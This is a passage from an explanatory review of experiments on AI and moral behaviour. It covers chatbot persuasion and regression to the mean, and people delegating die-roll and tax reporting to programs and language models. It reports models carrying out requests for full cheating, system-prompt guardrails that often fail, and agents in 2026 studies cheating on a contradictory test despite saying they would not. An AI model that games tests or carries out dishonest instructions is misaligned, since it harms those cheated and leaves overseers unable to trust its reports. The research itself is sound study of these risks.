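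Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for and stayed there, while the average rating in the control rounds hardly changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues concluded that short conversations can have a lasting effect on people's moral values without their noticing.

### How regression to the mean can imitate persuasion

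Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. Someone's rating of a case depends partly on a stable opinion and partly on chance, such as their mood or how they read the scale. Unusually high ratings are more likely than others to have been pushed up by chance. The chance part will probably differ next time, so those ratings tend to fall when people rate the case again. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

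If the spread of ratings stays about the same and nothing else changes, then

expected second rating = m + r(x − m),

where x is the first rating, m is the average of all first ratings, and r is the correlation between first and second ratings. The average first rating in Teng and colleagues' experiment was about 6. Suppose that r is 0.8, which would make the ratings fairly stable. Cases that started at 7.5 should then fall to 6 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 7.2, and cases that started at 3.2 should rise to 6 − 0.8 × 2.8, or about 3.8. These figures are illustrative, because the true correlation is unknown, but they show that ratings would shift in both of the chatbot's intended directions without any persuasion.

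The problem comes from using the first rating to choose the direction of the arguments. Participants received arguments for leniency whenever their first rating was high and for strictness whenever it was low, so persuasion and regression to the mean would always move the second rating in the same direction.

The flat average in the control rounds does not rule out regression to the mean, because those rounds mixed high and low ratings. Suppose half the control cases started at 8 and half at 4, for an average of 6. With the same correlation, they would regress to 7.6 and 4.4, and the average would still be 6.

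Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how convincing such an illusion can be. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that other students' average rating would appear on the screen after each one, although they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that they had moved significantly towards the group's ratings, even though they had never seen them. The computer had tended to assign lower group ratings to faces the student had rated highly, and higher ones to faces the student had rated poorly. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

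Regression toward the mean and real influence can also both affect a study's results. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) added a control group to the same kind of experiment. They found that regression had distorted the results but that some real conformity remained.

### What Teng and colleagues reply

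Teng and colleagues addressed the objection in their supplement. They split the control cases by whether they had started above or below 5, then compared each set with the persuaded cases that had started on the same side. This comparison is appropriate because both groups in each pair should regress in the same direction.

Immediately after the chat, the persuaded ratings had moved significantly more than the matching control ratings, both towards leniency (p = 0.045) and towards strictness (p = 0.008). The control ratings had not changed significantly, perhaps because people remembered their answers from five minutes earlier. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the samples were small and the result for leniency was only just significant.

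The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the difference between them shrank. Teng and colleagues interpret the stable ratings as lasting persuasion, but those ratings may have remained low partly because they would have fallen by then even without the chatbot.

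A more direct test would compare the change from the first rating to the two-week rating in persuaded and control cases that started equally high. Teng and colleagues instead compared the ratings given just after the chat with those given two weeks later, which does not show how much of the original effect remained. They also report a significant overall difference at two weeks (p = 0.043), but they counted movement in the chatbot's intended direction for the persuaded cases and any increase as positive for the control cases. Regression to the mean therefore inflates the figure for the persuaded cases and largely cancels out in the figure for the control cases.

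A better design would choose the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the participant's first rating. Some people who began at 8 would then hear arguments for leniency and others arguments for strictness, and regression to the mean would affect both groups equally. It would also address another weakness of the control rounds, in which nobody discussed the moral case. Five minutes of thinking about a case might soften an extreme judgment whichever side the chatbot took.

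Some studies, such as those of sycophancy, have to measure change in a direction that depends on the participant's initial view. The control group then needs to be split by the same rule. Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants who leaned the same way, some of whom had chatted with the AI and some of whom had not. Regression to the mean would have moved both groups towards the middle, so it cannot explain why the chat moved people further in the direction they already leaned.

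### Ratings, intentions and conduct

The experiments also differ in how they measure moral influence. Teng and colleagues recorded ratings of other people's behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues recorded mainly how people judged their own behaviour and whether they intended to make amends. Maier and colleagues recorded a decision that could cost participants up to £97. A change in one of these measures does not guarantee a change in another.

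Even two ratings of the same case can respond differently to persuasion. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, and the persuasive chatbot had little consistent effect on the answers. Two weeks later, the punishment ratings did not differ significantly overall from those in the control rounds.

Intentions are closer to conduct, but participants can state an intention without having to act on it. The follow-up study that reused Cheng and colleagues' measures asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". Agreeing arguably expresses a sense of obligation as much as a plan.

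Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in an exploratory analysis of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming advice. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but it is easier than apologising in person. A researcher could go further by asking participants, a week after they had discussed a real conflict, whether they had apologised, or by asking the other person.

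People's opinions of a chatbot are an even poorer guide to its influence. Maier and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure, yet people donated similar amounts whether the chatbot or a human advised them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar gap between opinion and influence. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but did not make people measurably more willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

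The most direct comparison of attitudes and conduct comes from politics. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems try to persuade people to support real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

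Versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst of the eight for getting people to sign it.

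A moderate correlation could have gone undetected with so few versions to compare, especially since all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts. Still, the finding is a good reason not to choose between chatbots based on ratings alone when the question is what people will do.

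## Measuring what people ask machines to do for them

In research on delegation, the principal is the person who hands over a task, and the agent is the human or machine that carries it out. If researchers counted only false reports, they would miss dishonest principals whose agents refused to cheat and wrongly blame honest principals whose machines cheated without being asked.

In their experiments on delegation, Köbis and colleagues measured how much cheating people requested separately from how often agents complied. They expected people to request more cheating when they could give a vague instruction and leave the dishonest part to the machine, which gave them moral wiggle room. They also expected machines to follow dishonest instructions more often than human agents, who may feel uncomfortable and refuse.

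### Four ways to report a die roll

In Study 1, all 597 participants saw the same ten die rolls on a screen. The rolls added up to 35, and each reported point paid one cent, so an honest report earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

- Rules: participants stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
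- Training data: participants chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one exaggerated some rolls, and one contained only sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, because programmers rarely inspect all of their data.
- Goal: participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then adjusted the reports to reach a total between 35 and 60 that depended on the dial.

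Dishonest participants had to state the lie explicitly only in the rules group. In Study 2, another 801 people did the same task, but those in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated. The table shows the share of honest participants, with 95% confidence intervals. For Study 2, the delegation rows cover only those who delegated.

| Method | Honest, approximately | Study 1 interval | Study 2 interval |
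|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest when they chose training data or set a goal. They had not predicted the drop in honesty when people wrote rules, since writing down a lie should feel about as bad as telling it. The program's presence may have made cheating easier, or people may find it easier to write a dishonest rule once, in advance, than to lie about one roll after another.

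The 95% in the first row is high for a die-roll task, probably because the roll appeared on a screen where the researchers could check it. This applied to every group, so it does not explain the differences between them.

Studies 1 and 2 compared delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself, but not with delegating to a person. They therefore cannot show whether people would behave any better if they set the same dial for a human assistant. Managers also give employees vague targets without asking how they meet them, so the results are evidence about vague instructions and only indirectly about machines.

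### Whether the dial exaggerates dishonesty

The three interfaces also differed in how many dishonest choices they offered. The researchers sorted participants into honest, partial cheating and full cheating by different rules for each interface:

| Method | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Every report matches the roll | Reports add up to more than the rolls but are not all sixes | Every report is a six |
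| Writing rules | Every rule matches the roll | Requested reports add up to more than the rolls but are not all sixes | Every rule asks for a six |
| Choosing training data | The honest set | The set with some exaggeration | The set with only sixes |
| Setting a goal | The "maximize accuracy" end of the dial | Any of the five positions in between | The "maximize profit" end |

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have produced about 14% honesty, almost exactly what the researchers found. Random choice among three training sets would have produced 33%. Random rules would have produced almost none, because six numbers filled in at random would match all six rolls about once in 47,000 attempts. Participants who were careless, or who simply preferred a middle setting, could therefore make the dial seem more corrupting than it was.

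The distribution of answers shows that participants did not all choose at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who set the dial dishonestly chose full cheating. They made up roughly 28% to 44% of everyone who used the dial, two to three times the share that random choice would produce. When people reported the rolls themselves, only about 5% cheated at all. The dial therefore increased deliberate cheating, but probably by less than the drop in honesty from 95% to 15%.

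The researchers addressed part of this problem by repeating the analysis with the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and all the main findings held. This check matters because the categories treat a small departure from honesty as partial cheating. If the dial's positions were evenly spaced, moving it one step from the honest end would add only about four cents.

The numerical measure does not solve the problem of random choice, however, because the honest position is at one end of the dial, so every error is in the dishonest direction. If the positions are evenly spaced, people who set the dial at random would request an average total of 47.5 and appear to be taking half of the money available from cheating, without having meant to cheat.

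Second, the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results. This makes it less likely that people had misunderstood what "accuracy" meant, but the new labels do not change how many positions count as dishonest.

A separate group of participants predicted what a program trained on each of the three data sets would do, and the most common prediction was correct each time. This shows that the data sets were understandable, although some people may have misread them.

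A more direct test would give every group the same options. For example, people who report for themselves could choose one of seven totals between 35 and 60. If nearly all of them still chose 35, the number of dishonest options could not explain the low honesty among people who used the dial.

Participants may also take a setting for maximum profit as a sign that the researchers consider cheating acceptable. That would still be a real effect of the interface, but Köbis and colleagues proposed a different one, that vagueness lets people avoid admitting to themselves that they are asking for a lie. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern to support either explanation.

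### When people choose whether to delegate

Participants in Study 2 chose whether to use the program, so those who delegated may have differed from those who did not. For example, people who wanted to cheat might have been especially keen to delegate. The analysis compared only the delegators with the control group, in which nobody could delegate.

Study 1 largely rules out self-selection as the explanation for the main result, because nobody in it could choose whether to delegate. People who chose to delegate in Study 2 were also about as honest as those who had to delegate in Study 1, so would-be cheaters do not seem to have been much more likely to delegate. The share of people who delegated was similar across interfaces, at 53% with rules, 51% with training data and 50% with the dial. Köbis and colleagues had expected the two vaguer interfaces to be more popular.

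Self-selection matters more for predicting what happens when a company offers people a machine but doesn't require them to use it. Of the 200 people who could use the dial, 99 did. Suppose, for illustration, that about 16% of those 99 were honest, and that the 101 who reported for themselves were as honest as the control group, at 95%. Honesty in the whole group would then be about 56%. Researchers should therefore also report results for everyone offered the machine, including those who turned it down.

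### Requests in ordinary language

Language models let people give a machine exactly the same kind of instruction they would give a person. In Study 3, each of 390 principals reported ten die rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a human agent and wrote another for a chatbot, in random order. One of these three tasks, chosen at random, determined their pay.

Instructions can be ambiguous, so the researchers classified each one in three ways. Principals reread their own instructions and stated which number they had wanted the agent to report for each of ten rolls. GPT-4 and human raters also judged the instructions, without knowing whether each was meant for a person or a machine.

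The principals said that 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating. GPT-4's figure was 26%. The human raters' figure was 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. A researcher could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how dishonest the principals were, depending on the method. People asked for far less cheating than with the dial on all three measures. The principals' and GPT-4's figures were also close to the 25% who cheated with rules.

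Principals did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to, whichever method the researchers used. But each principal wrote instructions for both a machine and a person, and may have wanted to be consistent or reused the same wording. An experiment in which each principal instructs only one kind of agent would avoid this problem.

Study 4 replaced the die rolls with the tax-reporting game, in which the tax goes to the Red Cross. This time, Köbis and colleagues found that principals intended machines to declare a slightly smaller share of income (82.9% on average) than people (85.0%, p = 0.001). Neither human raters nor GPT-4 detected a significant difference in the instructions. Principals may have written similar instructions despite slightly different intentions, or the instructions may have expressed the difference too weakly for others to notice.

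The tax analysis covers 695 of the 993 people recruited. The researchers removed 41 probable bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense for the task, many of whom had asked the agent to calculate the tax or change its rate. The result therefore describes people who understood the game. Actual users may give muddled instructions more often than this group did.

### Whether the agent obeys

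The researchers then gave the instructions to agents. In the die-roll version, 975 people each carried out four instructions, without knowing whether the principal had written them for a human or a machine. An agent could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal had wanted, so refusing to cheat cost money. GPT-4 carried out the same instructions without payment. The tax version used 869 human agents and similar incentives.

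Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. They differed most when the principal wanted full cheating. The table combines the number of requests for full cheating with the compliance rates that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how many fully dishonest reports these requests would produce per 100 instructions of all kinds.

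| Task | Requests for full cheating | Human compliance | GPT-4 compliance | Resulting reports, human agents | Resulting reports, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 110 of 780 | 42% | 93% | 6 | 13 |
| Tax | 145 of 1,390 | 26% | 61% | 3 | 6 |

The same requests therefore led to about twice as much full cheating when GPT-4 carried them out. A researcher would have missed this difference by studying only the principals, and might have blamed the principals for it after studying only the final reports.

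The difference in wording between instructions for people and for machines does not explain the gap in compliance. Each kind of agent also received the instructions written for the other. GPT-4 still complied with requests for full cheating that principals had written for people, and many people still refused requests written for machines.

The gap in the tax game came from how often agents compromised. When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all the income in 35% of their reports, so a measure that counted only full honesty would have shown no difference. But human agents declared part of the income in 39% of their reports and none in 26%, while GPT-4 declared part of it in only 4% and none in 61%. People seem to have softened the dishonest request, whereas the model almost always either rejected it or carried it out completely.

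The human agents worked anonymously for strangers and risked only a small bonus. An employee who could lose her job by refusing might obey more often, which would narrow the gap in obedience between people and machines.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat a model that fails to give a usable answer. Köbis and colleagues had planned to include Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but dropped it because it often wrote unrelated text or did not follow the instruction. Excluding it is reasonable if it could not do the task. But a model that refuses to cheat also fails to follow the instruction, so researchers need to distinguish refusal from inability before they exclude a model.

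### Guardrails and other models

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Overall, the four models complied with roughly 95% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game when no safeguards were added.

The researchers then added guardrails, which are instructions or training measures meant to stop an AI system from carrying out a harmful request. These guardrails were short messages in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instruction, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting.

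Guardrails generally reduced cheating but often did not stop it. An explicit ban at the end of the principal's instruction worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only guardrail that led the three newer models to refuse most of the time, whereas the older GPT-4 mostly refused under every guardrail.

The most effective guardrail, a ban on the specific kind of cheating, is also the hardest to use. A principal who wants to cheat will not add one, so the company running the system would have to, and it would need to know in advance which kind of dishonesty to forbid. A general message in the system prompt would be much easier to apply to many tasks, but it worked less well.

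All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and there is no known retest of either task with models from 2026. The compliance rates are therefore not reliable estimates for current systems. The results for people who wrote rules or set the dial are less dated, because those participants instructed simple programs rather than language models.

Two recent studies of cheating by AI agents suggest that much could depend on the choice of model. In one, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams and had an opportunity to cheat. When the teammate that could have influenced them stayed silent, none of the 60 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 cheated, while all 60 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 78%, so an average across models would not describe any of them well.

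The second study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), compared what models chose in written dilemmas with what they did in a programming task. One test in the task contradicted the specification, so a model could pass it only by violating the specification. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 attempts at the task. Across all the models and levels of pressure, stated willingness to cheat was unrelated to actual cheating. Asking a model whether it would obey a dishonest request is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will.

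Neither study retests the delegation experiments, because the agents took shortcuts on their own initiative and not at a principal's request. But the second study suggests that delegation researchers could usefully record whether an agent discloses its cheating, as well as whether it complies with a request to cheat. In 70 of its 83 cheating attempts, Kimi K3 explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. When an agent reports that it has broken a rule, the principal can still put things right.

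### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Other experiments found that people behaved better when they acted through machines. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied a social dilemma with self-driving cars, in which each person's interest conflicted with the group's. People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers took part.

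In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said that the researchers had thought AI representatives might make people more selfish, based on earlier work on human intermediaries. They found the opposite, and concluded that programming a car in advance makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent.

In a study by de Melo, people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, but those who only had to state in advance what they would do in each situation behaved just as fairly. The benefit may therefore come from planning ahead, and a machine may not be necessary.

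In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested delegation in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could contribute zero, two or four in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, an average of two units per player per round, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

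Some groups played for themselves. In others, each participant either chose one of five ready-made agents or configured an agent, which then played all ten rounds.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that participants selected | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 87.5% |

Eight of the 12 human groups succeeded, compared with 20 of the 23 that delegated. The difference is encouraging but uncertain, because each group succeeds or fails as a whole and there were few groups. A rough calculation with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.20, so chance could easily explain the difference.

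The menu of options could have affected these results, as it may have affected the results with the dial, because people who select an agent can only be as selfish as the available agents allow. The results from groups that configured their own agents partly address this concern, since participants could program an agent never to contribute. Only 8.3% did so, while 41% chose agents that contributed when others were giving too little.

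Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device because, once it starts playing, its owner cannot give in to temptation or retaliate when others contribute too little. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later experiment in which people could revise their agent's strategy. These participants still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people who played for themselves, so the commitment may not need to be absolute.

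Payoffs varied more between participants when agents played, and Han and colleagues suggest that this inequality may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of principals also preferred to do similar tasks themselves in future. If people act on that preference, delegation will spread more slowly than we would expect from its convenience.

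These findings are compatible with the increase in dishonesty, because people face different temptations in the two tasks. In the shared-loss game, cooperation can collapse when players react to one another, and a fixed plan prevents this. In the die-roll task, nobody reacts and the money from lying is available from the start, so planning ahead does not remove the temptation. A fixed plan can even make cheating easier, because the principal decides once and does not have to repeat the lie.

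The interface is a less convincing explanation because programming a car's choices and writing rules for a die-roll program both require explicit instructions, yet writing rules reduced honesty. A researcher could separate the effects by using the same interface for both tasks and including a group that plans ahead without a machine.

Delegation can also affect the people who deal with the agent. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how people treated a language model when their partner had chosen to delegate to it with how they treated it when it had taken over at random. They scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour in the first case and 0.55 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. People therefore did not seem to punish a partner for delegating.

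### Whether people would keep using a moral machine

If machines can commit their users to good conduct, people might choose them for that reason. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which demand for such machines eventually destroys itself. Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each player chooses either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both players see the other's choice of AI before they act.

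The table shows what a player earns, using the payoffs from the paper's illustration.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Selfish players care only about these payoffs, so they always prefer to defect. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both players cooperate, which raises the value of that outcome to 6. They want to cooperate if the other player probably will too, but they cannot tell who is selfish.

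If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p to a conditional cooperator and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better only if p is above one half. So if 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, they all defect when no AI is available, and everybody earns 1.

The moral AI solves this problem because its users visibly cannot defect, so a conditional cooperator who meets a user can safely cooperate. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If nobody else uses the moral AI, the first conditional cooperator to adopt it has an expected payoff of 6x, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her and selfish players will exploit her. She gets 1 without it, so adoption is worthwhile when x is above one sixth.

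When x is 40%, the model predicts that 70% of conditional cooperators will adopt the moral AI. The payoffs in the table imply that conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average and selfish players about 2.1. Both groups earn more than they would without AI, but selfish players gain more because they can exploit people whose machines cannot defect.

Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators then falls towards one sixth, and the share of people using the moral AI falls to zero. Cooperation disappears again, and fewer people are willing to cooperate than before the technology arrived.

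Imperfections in the technology can slow or extend this process. If players see each other's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful, so people abandon it earlier and the decline stops at about 21%. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, allowing users to defect, the moral AI becomes slightly more attractive to them and the decline continues to about 16%.

The result also depends on players having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who does not. Selfish players then adopt it too, because they need it to find partners, and they no longer earn more than conditional cooperators. But selfish players have the advantage in other possible outcomes, so letting players refuse does not guarantee that cooperation survives.

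The model is a theory about populations over long periods, and no experimental data supports it. It also leaves out the psychological effect that Köbis and colleagues studied, because delegating does not make anyone in the model feel better about cheating.

One of Köbis and colleagues' supplementary experiments provides some evidence about demand. Principals saw how human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls, then chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But an honest agent had no strategic value in that task, because there was no other player to reassure. To test Ao and Wu's theory, an experiment would have to show each player's choice of agent to a partner and track, over many rounds, whether people who chose the moral machine kept using it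 after selfish partners exploited them.

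## Measuring conduct toward machine partners and after watching machines

In a delegation experiment, the machine acts for the participant. In a partner experiment, the machine earns money alongside the participant, so the researcher has to decide what happens to the machine's earnings. In a role model experiment, the machine doesn't have to earn money, because it only has to act while the participant watches. Few researchers have combined a machine role model with a task that measures ethical conduct.

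### Who receives the machine's earnings

Researchers mostly use economic games to study how people treat machine partners. Besides the dictator and public goods games, they often use the trust game. The first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can cooperate, which gives each player 70 points, or defect, which gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing.

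Suppose the first player is a machine that has left the decision to the second player, and each point is worth two cents. Cooperating costs the second player 60 cents. If a person receives the machine's points, cooperating earns that person $1.40, and defecting is selfish in the ordinary sense. If nobody receives them, cooperating benefits no other participant, so it is hard to call defecting unethical. If the experimenter keeps them, only the research budget gains, as it does when someone reports honestly in the usual die-roll task.

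In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 did not say what happened to the machine's earnings, which left participants to guess. They then compared different arrangements for these earnings in one experiment with 1,198 people in the US, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money.

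Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one better for herself and the other better for her partner. Some played a dictator game, and others played a version in which the partner had first made a kind or unkind move. The table shows how often they chose the generous division, with both games combined.

| Partner, and who receives its earnings | Earlier studies using this arrangement | Generous choices |
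|---|---|---|
| A person, who keeps them | – | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved participant receives them | 7 | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer receives them | 2 | 23.5% |
| A machine, which "keeps" them | 14 | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody receives them | 5 | 9.4% |
| A machine; the instructions do not say | 132 | 14.5% |

Placing a machine between the participant and a human recipient reduced generous choices by about six percentage points. Removing the recipient reduced them by another 10 to 15 points. Most of the apparent difference between how participants treated people and machines therefore came from whether a person received the money. In the dictator game alone, naming an uninvolved participant as the recipient almost doubled sharing compared with not mentioning a recipient, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

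The researchers also estimated β, the weight that people put on the partner's earnings when they are ahead of the partner. Ignoring reciprocity, a person who is ahead values an outcome at

(1 − β) × own earnings + β × partner's earnings.

Raising the partner's earnings by £1 is then worth β to her, and giving up an amount c costs her (1 − β)c. She breaks even when c = β/(1 − β). With a human partner, β was 0.35, so people would give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's earnings by £1. They would give up about 31 pence when the partner was a machine that earned money for a person. When no person received the machine's earnings, β was close to zero.

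A statistical model that sorted participants into types classed 11% of those with a human partner as "spiteful", meaning that they wanted to be ahead of their partner. It classed 55% as spiteful when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to nobody. The label is misleading for this second group, because reducing those earnings harms nobody.

Saying nothing about who gets the machine's money may also give people an excuse. Of the participants who received no information, 41.9% later said that nobody got the money, and 3.8% said that the experimenter kept it. The researchers showed the same instructions to 150 people who made no decisions and so had nothing to justify. Of these, 18.2% thought nobody got the money, and 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people believe what suits them.

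The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because money that nobody receives stays with the experimenter. Combining the answers "nobody" and "the experimenter", which the paper does not do, gives shares of about 46% and 40%, a much smaller gap. People may still find "nobody" the more comfortable answer, but both groups were about equally likely to believe that no other participant would lose.

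### Cooperation lost when a bot is revealed

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner.

The researchers varied the partner's true nature and its label independently, as an advice experiment can do with texts and their labels. About half the participants played with a person and half with a bot, and the researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, overlooks occasional lapses and retaliates against prolonged defection.

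Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, whatever they believed about the partner. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot therefore got more cooperation than a real person when participants took it for a human, but lost this advantage when they knew it was a bot. Another 190 participants were told that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

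The label had no significant effect in the first round, and the gap appeared in the second. In a repeated game, each player reacts to the other, so a small difference can grow. S++ adjusts its target payoff as it learns, and it lowered this target further with participants who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The ten-point gap therefore reflects both people's attitude to bots and S++'s response to their behaviour. Measuring the attitude alone requires a game with a single decision.

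### Exploiting a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that used such games with 1,975 US participants. The experiments tested two possible reasons why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect a machine to be selfish and protect themselves, or they might expect it to cooperate and take advantage of it.

The second player in the trust game can separate these explanations, because she already knows that the first player has cooperated. The researchers also used three games in which both players choose at once:

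- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays more.
- In chicken, defecting pays more against a cooperator, but two defectors both earn nothing.
- In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator beats the other player but costs the defector money.

In a new game called reciprocity, the partner takes a risk that can help the participant but cannot earn the partner anything extra. The participant then either splits four tokens equally or takes them all. The researchers matched the AI player's choice frequencies to those they had recorded among people, so they could truthfully describe it as similar to humans. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

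| Game and role | With a person | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with the AI system than with other people in games where they could profit from their partner's cooperation. Mistrust does not explain these gaps, because participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI system as from people. A wish to beat the machine does not explain them either, because cooperation in the stag hunt did not differ significantly between AI and human partners. In the reciprocity game, participants who took everything also felt less guilty when the partner was an AI system.

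The trust result is very strong, but the results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are borderline. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both p-values would be just above the usual 5% threshold.

All these gaps are harder to interpret because the instructions in the main experiments did not say what happened to the AI system's points. A participant who took 100 points in the trust game may have thought she was exploiting a kind partner or declining to waste money on a program. Lower guilt is consistent with either belief.

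Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating two of the games with another 636 people and telling half of them that the AI system's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Participants still exploited the AI system in the trust game, though less clearly in the game of chicken. But the institution was unnamed, and the researchers acknowledge that benefiting an institution is not the same as benefiting a particular human.

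In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) report that in two games, US participants again cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

### One AI player among several people

Two experiments from 2026 placed an apparent AI player in a group and reached opposite results. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The bot was labelled either human or AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, players saw only the group's total contribution.

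People contributed 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. They gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. The label made no significant difference, with average contributions 0.4 tokens lower under the AI label (90% confidence interval −3.75 to 2.95). The researchers concluded that any effect was smaller than five tokens, although they had not registered this test in advance.

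The interval is probably too narrow because the main statistical model treated participants as separate cases, even though they played in about 80 groups of three and reacted to one another. 18.6% of participants doubted what they had been told about their group. Leaving them out did not produce a significant difference, but it made the estimate less precise.

The bot's strategy also had no significant effect on how much people contributed. If people hardly responded to whether the fourth player gave everything or nothing, they had little reason to respond to what it was called.

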